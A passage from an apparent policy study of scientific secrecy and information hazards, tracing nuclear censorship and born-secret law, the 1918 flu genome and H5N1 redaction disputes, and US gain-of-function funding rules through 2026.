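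A second case showed how much the system depended on authors recognising the significance of their results. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton predicted that a reactor could produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium, and Szilard persuaded him to delay the paper. A few weeks later the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of the process Turner described but had not connected it with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped persuade editors to accept Breit's plan.

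Breit's review began eighteen months before the United States entered the war, and most physicists soon joined war projects and stopped submitting papers. They already had strong reasons to cooperate when the review began. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley, writing as the French army was collapsing, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but physicists were now "essentially on a war basis". In 1939 Szilard had asked for the same restraint from people who were still at peace and thought a bomb unlikely.

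### The missing papers

In the Soviet Union, the physicist Georgy Flyorov had been trying to persuade colleagues and officials to restart nuclear research, which had stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941. He then noticed that American journals were no longer printing new papers on nuclear physics. He rightly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one. The physicists' censorship hid their results but revealed that Americans were taking the bomb seriously, which was at least as important.

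Flyorov's letter may not have made much difference, because Stalin's spies had already told him more. Soviet intelligence first learned of Anglo-American discussions of a bomb in September 1941, according to a history published by OSTI, the US energy department's office for scientific information. Soon afterwards it obtained a British government committee's report concluding that a bomb was feasible. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap, and nearly a year passed before Stalin ordered a modest research project in September 1942. A review of Holloway's work in The New York Review of Books (1995) leaves open whether the letter alone would have been enough to prompt the project.

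Even so, the drop in publications was a real signal, and such a signal is hard to avoid when a whole field publishes much less. Breit's committee did approve some harmless papers, but to conceal the change, American physicists would have had to keep publishing at close to the normal rate. Most of them had left for secret work and had nothing harmless to publish.

### The Smyth Report

On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government released Smyth's history to the public. It described the scale of the project, the scientific principles and the main methods of producing material for a bomb, but left out technical details. It also had a section on Breit's censorship.

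*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of what Soviet spying might teach people who regulate AI, gives several reasons for the release. Officials believed that citizens of a democracy ought to know about nuclear weapons, and that the Soviet Union could easily learn most of the contents anyway. A single official account also told journalists and tens of thousands of former employees what they could talk about. Without it, leaks would continue, and the government could not control what they revealed. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, worried that the leaks might "start a scientific battle which would end up in congress".

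Groves was famously strict about security, so his approval of the Smyth Report surprised people. He thought the valuable secrets were the advanced technical details. His critics replied that a rival would save more time by knowing the general outline. The historian Michael Gordin, whom *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites, concluded that in the late 1940s the critics were more right than wrong. Soviet managers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and a primer for the thousands of engineers they had drafted into the work. Its omissions also suggested which methods would probably not work.

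Neither side in the argument knew that the Soviet Union already had many of the details. Spies had given it about 10,000 pages of technical material, including the design of the plutonium bomb. These papers filled some of the gaps in the outline, which made it more useful than Groves expected. The Soviet case is therefore a poor test of how much an outline would have helped a country without spies, which would have had to work out the missing details itself.

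### The Atomic Energy Act and "born secret"

Wartime secrecy had depended on voluntary agreement, military authority and contracts. Congress replaced these with a permanent law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which it revised in 1954. The Act put nuclear energy under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a legal category of information called restricted data. The 1954 version defines restricted data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material that fuels them, and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or formally removed from the category.

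This definition is the source of the born-secret rule, although the phrase is not in the Act. Ordinarily, information is classified only when an official decides that a particular piece of government information needs protection. The law on restricted data covers the whole subject in advance, and officials decide only what to release. Read literally, the Act applies even to a physicist with no government contract or access to secrets who works out something about weapons at home. Her notes would be restricted data. Congress was writing the law soon after a Soviet spy ring was exposed in Canada, and it wanted discoveries protected from the moment they were made.

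The discoverer cannot release the information herself. Under the 1954 Act, the Commission could declassify data if publication would cause no "undue risk to the common defense and security". If the data mainly concerned the military use of weapons, the Defense Department had to agree, and the president settled disagreements. The Department of Energy now has the Commission's role. The Act also requires continuous review of what can be released. The 1954 revision opened civilian nuclear power to private companies, which needed access to much previously secret knowledge.

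British scientists had helped build the American bomb, but the 1946 Act cut off almost all nuclear cooperation with Britain. The British government then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. The Act was meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, but it made an ally repeat much of the work without preventing it from getting the weapon.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the government's weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to see how much protection the secrets still gave. Four countries had tested nuclear weapons by then, and the "Nth country" was whichever came next. The laboratory hired young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience and asked them to design a bomb with a militarily significant yield. David Dobson and David Pipkorn started the work, and Robert Selden later replaced Pipkorn.

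They could use only unclassified sources from libraries and scientific publications. They could not build anything, so to test an idea they described the experiment in writing, and experienced weapons scientists told them what result it would have produced. They chose the harder of the two basic types of bomb because they thought the easier one would not prove enough.

The experiment ended in April 1967, after about three person-years of work. Livermore's specialists judged the result a credible weapon design. The laboratory classified its report, and the government later released a heavily redacted version.

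This is good evidence that by the mid-1960s a few trained physicists could work out a basic design without stealing any secrets. It also supports Groves's critics, since able people could reconstruct details from outlines and general physics. But weapons scientists gave the physicists reliable answers to questions that another country would have had to settle through its own laboratory work and failures. The physicists also worked after two decades of declassification, so the result does not show how long the same task would have taken in 1945. And they never had to produce any uranium or plutonium, which would have been most of the work for a government.

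### The *Progressive* case

Twelve years later the government went to court to protect a more advanced secret. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist and former air force pilot with little scientific training, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, about how hydrogen bombs work. He wanted to show that secrecy kept citizens out of decisions about nuclear weapons. Morland had no security clearance and worked from published material, interviews and tours of weapons plants.

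The Department of Energy saw the manuscript in early 1979 and concluded that it contained restricted data. It offered to rewrite the article without the sensitive parts, but the editors refused. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, ordered the magazine not to publish, first for a few days and then until the case was over. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide to a hydrogen bomb. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster, and that wrongly ruling for the magazine could lead to nuclear war. His order was a prior restraint, a government order that blocks something before it is published, which American courts very rarely allow.

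The government applied the born-secret rule in its broadest form, arguing that the technical content was restricted data even if Morland had found it in public sources. Meanwhile, the secret became harder to defend when a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found reports with relevant weapons information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put them after declassifying them by mistake. The publicity also drew in others, including Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons. He started a contest to design a hydrogen bomb and wrote a long letter to a senator explaining what he had worked out.

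On 16 September a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed Hansen's letter. The government dropped its case the next day, because an order against one magazine could no longer keep the information from the public. *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue. The appeal court never ruled, so nobody knows whether applying the born-secret rule to a private citizen would have survived a full constitutional challenge.

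The injunction kept the article out of print for about six months, but made the subject far more interesting to people like Hansen. This was the same sort of attention hazard as *Spycatcher*, but with much more dangerous subject matter. The episode shows that a court order against one publisher is weak protection when other people can assemble the same facts, though it does not prove that the information was harmless.

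### How much of the delay came from secrecy

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after the first American test. In an October 1946 estimate reproduced in a CIA study, American intelligence analysts had expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953.

American secrecy had largely failed by then. Groves's security forces tapped telephones and opened mail but did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos (Wellerstein, 2015, *Why spy?*). Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said in a 1950 interview that one of the spies, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had sped up the Soviet bomb by between one and two years (*Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*). Holloway thought stolen secrets saved months or even years, according to a summary by Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). If Dean was right, perfect secrecy would have extended the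 American monopoly from four years to five or six.

The dates suggest that a lack of plutonium delayed the Soviet bomb more than a lack of design information did. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, more than four years before the first Soviet test. Soviet scientists had to check everything in it because they could not be sure it was reliable. Their first reactor for producing plutonium started only in June 1948, and they tested a bomb fourteen months later.

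The reactors needed uranium, and in August 1945 Soviet officials did not know where they would get it. A Soviet team had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, according to Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head. Groves claimed that December that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's supply of uranium and thorium, another possible nuclear fuel, but he had underestimated how much uranium there was. Once the Soviet government searched seriously, it found large deposits in East Germany and eventually as much as it needed. Official figures that Holloway cited to the Atomic Heritage Foundation show over 600,000 people in the Soviet programme in 1951, about half of them mining or looking for uranium.

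The two kinds of control also affected each other. Soviet ore was too poor to supply uranium for the simpler type of bomb without great expense, but it was good enough for making plutonium. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the stolen plutonium design helped the Soviet Union get around Western control of uranium. Better secrecy might have prolonged the ore shortage.

The hydrogen bomb offers a rough comparison with the atomic bomb, because spies helped the Soviet Union much less with it. Fuchs had passed on early American ideas, but Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), reports that they did not lead to a workable design, and that Soviet scientists kept trying to make one of them work until early 1954. Even without a useful stolen design, they tested a bomb similar to the successful American one in November 1955, three years after the first American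 test of that kind, which was a shorter gap than for the atomic bomb. By then the Soviet Union had a nuclear industry and experienced weapons scientists, neither of which it had in 1945.

Soviet secrecy harmed American judgement as well. The United States knew so little about the Soviet programme that advocates of the hydrogen bomb could argue in 1950 that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. President Truman approved the bomb that January, against the advice of the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers.

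Mark and Scher concede that the Atomic Energy Act may have helped indirectly to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, since nine countries have them and no known terrorist group does. The Act probably made it harder to start a weapons program, especially in the early years, and keeping the details of advanced designs secret may still slow a newcomer. But the Nth Country Experiment suggests that by the 1960s the basic design was no longer a serious barrier to a competent government. The plants that enrich uranium or produce plutonium remained expensive and conspicuous long after that, and governments could restrict sales of the equipment and inspect the sites. Most of the later delay probably came from these obstacles and from the many countries that could have built a bomb but chose not to try.

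## The influenza papers of 2005 and 2011

In October 2005 American government and university scientists published the complete genome of the influenza virus that killed an estimated 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. They also reported rebuilding the virus and testing it in mice. The papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature*, and the sequence went into GenBank, a free online database that the US government runs. Six years later two laboratories submitted papers on a different influenza virus, and this time the government asked the journals to leave out the methods.

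The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advised on both the 2005 and 2011 papers. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, which first appeared in *Nature* in 2012, traces the board's origin to the anthrax letters of 2001. After the attacks, a National Academies panel listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved close scrutiny and proposed a national board to consider them. The board's members came from biology, medicine, law and national security. They could advise the government but had no power to stop a journal from publishing anything.

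### The decision to publish the 1918 genome

The NSABB took office in mid-2005, and the 1918 papers were the first it reviewed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research* describes how *Science* had already consulted three officials, including the heads of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. All three thought the benefits far outweighed the risks. At the last minute, the health secretary, Michael Leavitt, insisted that the board review the work, and it unanimously endorsed publication.

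Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, wrote afterwards that he could and would have printed the paper whatever their verdict. A presidential directive of 1985 allows researchers to publish work that the government has not classified. In 2005 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* also published a study of how terrorists might poison the milk supply, although the health department had asked it not to, as Holtcamp (2012) recounts in *One Study, Two Paths*.

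In an editorial beside the 1918 paper, the biologist Phillip Sharp suggested that the number of organizations involved in the decision could reassure people. But those organizations were less independent than this implies, since a CDC scientist had rebuilt the virus and the head of the CDC was one of the officials *Science* consulted. Paul Keim, a microbiologist who later became the board's acting chair, told *Nature* that he wished the board had had more time and that he had some regrets about the decision because of its effect on policy.

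### Kurzweil and Joy's objection

Within days, Kurzweil called for the government to "un-publish" the genome. In *A recipe for destruction*, which appeared in the *New York Times* on 17 October, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called the genome's publication "extremely foolish" and described the genome as essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction. They wrote that no responsible scientist would publish precise designs for an atomic bomb, and gave two reasons why the genome was worse.

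Kurzweil and Joy's first argument was that the virus would be easier to make from its genome than an atomic bomb from its design, because it requires no rare material such as plutonium or enriched uranium. Nuclear history supports this, since the shortage of plutonium probably delayed the Soviet bomb more than the shortage of design information did. Guarding the information therefore matters more when no rare material is needed. Kurzweil and Joy admitted that making the virus from scratch would be difficult, but thought it "far from impossible".

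Their second reason was the number of deaths. They wrote that an atomic bomb in a city could kill up to one million people, while a contagious and deadly virus could kill tens of millions, with some estimates in the hundreds of millions. The higher figures are doubtful for this virus. Its descendants have circulated for much of the time since 1918, so many people have some immunity, and doctors now have antibiotics for the pneumonia that often followed the flu. But even a tenth of the 1918 death toll would be five times their figure for a bomb.

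Their proposal was quite narrow. Scientists could publish particular insights, such as a mutation that helped explain why the virus was so deadly, without publishing the full sequence. Researchers who gave suitable security assurances could still have the rest. In an earlier statement of his own, reproduced in KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005), Kurzweil had wanted those researchers to pass a security investigation and face criminal penalties if they disclosed the full sequence. He also wanted Congress to ban such data from the government's public websites. The joint article called instead for international agreements among scientific organisations to limit such publications. It also called for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against natural or artificial viruses.

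Here Kurzweil applied his idea of fine-grained relinquishment to a real case. He was willing to have scientists study the 1918 virus, and even saw value in their having rebuilt it, but he wanted to keep one computer file from the public. The large defence programme also fit his view that society should answer dangerous technology with better defences. Restricting information was new, since his examples in 2000 had been rules about what engineers build. He was now asking for managed access to something scientists already knew.

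The genome stayed public. Kurzweil and Joy conceded that un-publishing it was like trying to get horses back into a barn, and a law about American government websites would not have affected copies that people anywhere in the world could already have made.

### What virologists wanted the genome for

The government had defended publication in advance. On 5 October, Fauci and Gerberding (2005), the heads of the two agencies, argued in *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus* that the genome would help scientists recognise the next pandemic. The bird flu H5N1 was then spreading in Asia, where it had killed 60 of the 116 people known to have caught it since late 2003. Researchers comparing the two viruses found that H5N1 already had some of the genetic changes they associated with human transmission in 1918, so surveillance laboratories could now watch for the others. Fauci and Gerberding also expected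 the work to reveal new targets for drugs and vaccines. The scientist who worked with the rebuilt virus in Atlanta gave similar reasons in Relias Media's *Risen from the dead*, and said he was trying to prepare better vaccines against the 1918 virus itself.

Kurzweil and Joy's plan would have kept some of these benefits. A laboratory that monitors birds might need only a list of the worrying changes. But a scientist checking that list needs the full sequence. The NSABB had said that one of its reasons for making the information widely available was to let others validate the findings.

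Fauci and Gerberding offered the further reassurance that the techniques in the papers were not new and that anyone with the will and means could already use them. This rather supports the case against publication, because if the techniques were common, the sequence was the part that an attacker lacked. They also contrasted the "certain benefits" of research with its "theoretical risks", but in 2005 nobody had made a vaccine or drug from the genome, so the benefits were largely a forecast too.

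### The bird flu papers

H5N1 rarely infects people and hardly ever spreads between them. About 60 per cent of people known to have caught it have died, although the true rate may be lower because people with mild cases may not see a doctor. Virologists disagreed about whether it could ever spread easily among mammals. In 2006 a panel at the NIH made this question a priority, and the NIH then funded two groups to study it, one led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo. Both groups produced altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people in influenza research.

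The experiments fell into at least two of the seven categories the National Academies panel had listed. Yet a member of the NIH's 2006 panel recalled that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface" when that panel recommended such work. Fouchier knew about the issue because he had sat on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. The political scientist Koos van der Bruggen, interviewed in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), said Fouchier had used the code when he began the project and believed he was complying with it. Scientists who follow the code are expected to think about misuse, but it does not specify which experiments to avoid.

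Fouchier announced his main result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who served on the NSABB, writes in *H5N1* that White House security staff saw the two manuscripts and took their concerns to the health department, which asked the board for advice. The board's members spent more than five weeks on the papers, exchanged hundreds of emails and agreed unanimously that the journals should print the conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. Approved scientists and health officials would get the full versions. On 20 December the government announced the request, which was the board's first for any restriction.

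The members explained their reasoning in a *Science* article, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They thought the public should learn that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, so that governments could prepare for this to happen in nature. But they judged the possible harm from publishing the details to be unusually large, and compared their situation with that of the physicists of the 1940s. One member, Arturo Casadevall, was at first very uncomfortable with cutting anything, but changed his mind when he concluded that the experiments were too easy to repeat.

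### From redaction to publication

The journals and researchers complied with the request, though *Science* wanted a written government plan for giving the missing details to scientists who needed them. On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in experiments that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. The pause was relinquishment in Joy's sense, on a small scale and for a limited time. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) records that the researchers extended the pause, which lasted a year.

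The World Health Organization (WHO) convened 22 people in Geneva in February. Most were influenza researchers, and some came from countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted papers under tight security and concluded that redaction was "not viable". They preferred full publication once the biosafety questions had been reviewed and the public had heard why the work mattered. They wanted the pause in experiments to continue until then. Fouchier and Kawaoka also clarified that their viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, which some readers of the original manuscripts had not understood.

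The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper, which had used a less dangerous virus, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers did not show how to make a virus both highly lethal and airborne. They also thought the findings would help surveillance and that withholding them would damage international cooperation. The six dissenters concluded that someone could misuse Fouchier's paper in the near term.

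Keim said that even the members who voted to publish were uneasy about how dangerous Fouchier's virus was, so the vote should not be read as a finding that the paper was safe. The board had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing, because the NIH director, Francis Collins, had told it that the government could not quickly set up a way to share the details selectively. David Relman, who voted against publication, saw no new data that made him think the virus was less dangerous. Michael Osterholm, another dissatisfied member, complained in a letter to the NIH that the presentations at the meeting had been one-sided in favour of publication, but an NIH official disagreed.

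Collins and the health secretary accepted the board's advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May. Fouchier's appeared in *Science* in June, after a separate dispute with his own government.

### Why redaction failed

The plan to redact the papers required a system for delivering the missing parts to people with a legitimate need for them, and none existed. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified, send the material securely to laboratories in many countries, and deal with any recipient who leaked it. Kenneth Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that there was no good international mechanism for this and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

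John Holdren, the White House science adviser, told a congressman in a letter that the government had never needed such a system because nobody had recommended withholding part of a paper before. The letter, reported in CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012), a story from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, also cited serious legal and procedural obstacles. The excuse is a little weak, because the NSABB had recommended in 2007 that the government develop strategies for communicating sensitive research, including restricted publication, and officials had done little about it.

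Findings from basic research are normally exempt from export controls if the researchers share them freely. When Fouchier and Kawaoka agreed to redact their papers, they lost this exemption, and American and Dutch export controls took effect, according to CIDRAP News' *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*. The plan to share the details with only a limited group therefore made it harder to share them with anyone abroad. Freedom-of-information laws in other countries might also have forced governments that received the details to release them.

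Redaction was also politically difficult. Countries with H5N1 outbreaks supplied virus samples to foreign laboratories, and in 2011, after years of argument, WHO members had agreed that those countries should get a share of the benefits. Officials in Indonesia, where the virus had ruined poultry farmers, saw redaction as a decision to keep the results from them.

Even a working system might not have protected much. Fouchier had already announced in Malta that an airborne version of H5N1 was possible, and the board itself wanted the journals to publish this conclusion. The conclusion was an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense, because anyone with a capable laboratory now knew the effort could succeed. Some of the scientists in Geneva added that the methods were standard, so a knowledgeable reader could work out the removed details.

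Redaction failed for these reasons in the spring of 2012, when both papers were finished, one result was already public, and nothing had been prepared. Managed access might still work for results that scientists have kept quiet from the start. Keim and several colleagues still thought controlled access would have been the best option for the H5N1 papers, and the whole board, including the dissenters, urged the government to build a system before the next case.

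### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government had a legal power over Fouchier's paper that the NSABB lacked. European rules from 2009, meant to prevent the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, require a licence to export certain goods and technical information. The controlled items include highly pathogenic avian influenza viruses. In March 2012 Dutch ministers said that sending the detailed manuscript outside the European Union would require a licence. In April Fouchier said he would submit it to *Science* without one because he did not want to set a precedent. A ministry spokeswoman said he could face up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. He applied under protest and received the licence on 27 April.

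His employer, Erasmus, then went to court over the principle, arguing that the work fell under the rules' exemptions for basic scientific research and for information already in the public domain. A Dutch court disagreed in September 2013. According to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013), the court reasoned that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal" and that scientists have no right to decide for themselves whether their work is basic. Fouchier had weakened his own case. As van der Bruggen pointed out, he called the work fundamental research in the legal dispute but elsewhere promoted it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines.

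In July 2015 an appeal court annulled the ruling on procedural grounds. In the court's view, Erasmus had nothing to complain about because it had received its licence. The judges did not say whether the government had been entitled to demand one. The *Progressive* case had ended similarly, when publication elsewhere made the dispute moot before the appeal court could rule. Van der Bruggen said most people assumed that Dutch researchers still needed a licence, and that anyone who wanted to contest this would have to sue before getting one. Since a lawsuit can take years, a scientist with a paper to publish has a strong reason to apply for the licence instead.

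Export law is poorly suited to controlling publication. Van der Bruggen thought that a paper in a Dutch journal might formally need no licence, even though people abroad could read it within minutes. It was also unclear what the law required for conference talks, and Fouchier had given his in Malta before anyone raised the question. A fixed list can also omit dangerous viruses. Fouchier noted that the 2013 ruling would not affect his planned work on H7N9, another bird flu, because it was not on the list. H7N9 had infected 135 people in China that year and killed 43 of them.

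### How dangerous the papers were

Fouchier thought the countries most at risk needed the full results so their laboratories could identify the dangerous mutations in birds and the countries could stamp out an outbreak before it spread to people. He also considered misuse unlikely. In remarks quoted in *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, he argued that terrorists had many easier options than genetically modifying bird flu.

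The dissenters on the board disputed the first claim, arguing that H5N1 might evolve differently in nature than it had in the laboratory, so a list of laboratory mutations could distract people from the ones that mattered. They added that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. If they were right, publication would have helped public health much less in the short term than Fouchier hoped.

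Some evidence supports the second claim. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014), in *Restricted Science*, argue that people can seldom repeat a difficult experiment from a published paper alone, because they lack much of the hands-on skill of those who did it. They describe two researchers at an American institute who worked side by side, with the same materials, to transplant a genome into a bacterium. The expert got 2,000 successful transplants and her colleague got 20. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye also criticise the NSABB for interviewing the lead scientists but not the people who did the laboratory work and could have explained how hard the experiments were.

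This is a reason to worry less about amateurs and small terrorist groups, but it is less reassuring about a state programme or a trained virologist who already has the skills. Supporters of publication tended to conflate the two kinds of reader. They said that redaction was pointless because experts could fill in the gaps, and that publication was safe because the work was too hard for terrorists. Both statements may be true, but they leave out the expert with bad intentions, who was also the hardest case for the board. Removing the methods might have delayed such a person only a little.

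### What the dispute cost

The papers came out about seven and eight months after the board first received them, and some H5N1 research stopped for a year. Nobody has shown that these delays harmed anyone's health. The board's reputation suffered more visibly. Its members had sworn to keep the discussions confidential, and Ehrlich complained that they therefore could not correct inaccurate leaks or answer critics who had never read the manuscripts.

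The board's independence was also in doubt. The NIH had paid for the research, managed the board and funded many of its members' laboratories. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who voted to publish both papers, admitted that the thought of offending the NIH had crossed his mind, though he said he had followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci called the idea of retaliation preposterous. Ehrlich wanted to replace the board with an independent presidential commission that would give the agency funding a project only a limited say about it.

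Researchers could also avoid the American system. Fouchier's group published a follow-up study in 2014 and stated in the acknowledgements that the NIH had not funded the work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye warned that other scientists might turn down American money for fear that the government would block their papers, leaving the government with less influence over the research it most wanted to watch.

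Almost everyone involved agreed that the review had come too late. On 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting, the US government issued a policy requiring its agencies to look for such risks in the projects they funded, from the proposal stage onward. Tom Inglesby, the director of a biosecurity centre in Baltimore, welcomed the policy because he thought early decisions were fairer to scientists and journals. Keim objected that it did not require a review by anyone without a stake in the research.

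## Biology since 2012: funding rules, mirror bacteria, genome models

After 2012, American administrations continued to control dangerous research mainly through funding, because the government can attach conditions to a grant without passing a law or censoring anyone. Funding rules apply before an experiment begins, so they mostly limit what scientists find out rather than what they may publish.

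### American funding rules since 2014

In the summer of 2014 the CDC discovered that its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax, and that one of its laboratories had sent out a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1. Someone also found old vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. Nobody had made any of these microbes more dangerous, but that October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza or the SARS or MERS coronaviruses deadlier in mammals or better at spreading between them through the air.

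Such experiments are usually called gain-of-function research. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) explains that this term is too broad to serve as a rule, because it covers any mutation that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and such mutations often occur in nature. The pause at first affected 21 projects, and the NIH later let ten of them continue.

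In December 2017 the health department replaced the pause with case-by-case review. If a proposal was likely to produce an enhanced virus that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent, the funding agency had to send it to a group of department officials, who advised whether to fund it. The department did not name the reviewers or publish their reasons. The reviewers approved new bird flu projects in the laboratories of Fouchier and Kawaoka, and the public learned of this in 2019 from a journalist at *Science*.

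The reviewers saw only the projects that funding agencies chose to send them, three in the first few years. The NIH did not send them its grant to the EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that paid for work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2021 the NIH told Congress that one altered virus in that project had made mice sicker than the original virus did, and that EcoHealth had broken the terms of its grant by not reporting this promptly. The altered virus was too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have caused the pandemic. The rules covered federal money spent abroad, but they relied on the funder to recognise the risk from a proposal and on the grantee to report unexpected results.

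The review did not cover work done without a federal grant. In 2022 researchers at Boston University combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the COVID-19 virus and infected mice with the hybrid. The NIH said it would look into whether the experiment should have gone through federal review. The university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself and had no duty to tell the NIH, although the researchers had used tools developed with federal grants. A university committee and the city's health commission had approved the work. The hybrid killed fewer mice than the early strain, so it was probably less alarming than the headlines suggested, but no federal official had considered the risk beforehand.

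The definition of a dangerous virus was also narrow. In *Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework for the Future of Science* (2023), the NSABB warned that focusing too much on pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent could lead officials to overlook other risky work. In May 2024, the Biden administration issued a policy that widened the definition and brought together the older rules on dual-use research. Scientists had to identify risky projects themselves. A committee at their institution reviewed those projects first, then the funding agency did, and, for the most dangerous viruses, so did the agency's parent department.

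The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an order suspending federally funded work that might be dangerous gain-of-function research and calling for a stricter policy within 120 days. The stricter policy was more than ten months late. In September the magazine Reason (2025) reported that the deadline had been missed and that the NIH still seemed to be funding some risky virology.

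### The policy of July 2026

Earlier American rules relied heavily on lists of pathogens, but the 2026 policy is based on an experiment's likely consequences (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). A list can leave out a dangerous virus, as the Dutch export rules left out H7N9. The United States Government now refuses to fund any experiment that seeks, or has a substantial risk of producing, one of seven outcomes, if it could also seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a microbe more transmissible, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who favours the ban, notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that it covers both the ferret experiments of 2011 and the rebuilding of the 1918 virus.

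The policy's definition of serious harm includes an information hazard. An official could therefore refuse to fund an experiment because of what people might learn from it, even if the virus never left the laboratory.

Projects that might fall under the ban go to a single review body outside the funding agency. It must publish its members' names, confirm that they have no conflict of interest and report each year on its recommendations. This partly answers Ehrlich's and Keim's complaints about the H5N1 review. The reviewers can also audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists have declared harmless, so they no longer depend entirely on what others send them. But the funding agencies set up the body, and its recommendations don't bind them. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill that a U.S. Senate committee approved, would create a separate Life Sciences Research Security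 Board that could block grants.

The United States Government says the policy replaces several complex and subjective rules with "a single, clear standard". But Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that officials could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". A cautious official could find that almost any study of drug resistance might produce a banned outcome, while a lenient one could use a footnote that says the possible benefit to medicine should be weighed against the harm. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, said she thought the policy was intended to discourage all kinds of research on infectious disease.

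The suspensions ordered in 2025 partly support the fear that officials will be too restrictive. Forty projects were still on hold in September 2026, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Officials had also stopped some work on antibodies. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and one of its officers said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead. Safer facilities would reduce the risk of an accident but do little about information hazards, because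 a published method is just as useful to an attacker however safe the original laboratory was.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that the suspended projects cannot restart until the review body exists and the agencies have issued detailed guidance. The guidance was due in mid-November, but in late November Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for its researchers, still advised them to watch for it. Some scientists on the suspended projects have therefore waited well over a year without learning whether their work is forbidden.

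An institution that takes federal life-science money must now check all its research against the definitions, whoever pays for it, and report any dangerous privately funded projects to its main federal funder every year. Under this rule the NIH would probably have heard about the Boston experiment, though perhaps only afterwards. The public might not hear about it at all, since the funder may treat such reports as confidential business information. A company or foundation laboratory with no federal money does not have to report anything. The policy bars federal money from going to countries of concern and requires an assessment of safety standards in other foreign countries, but it has no effect on research that other governments fund.

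### The call not to make mirror bacteria

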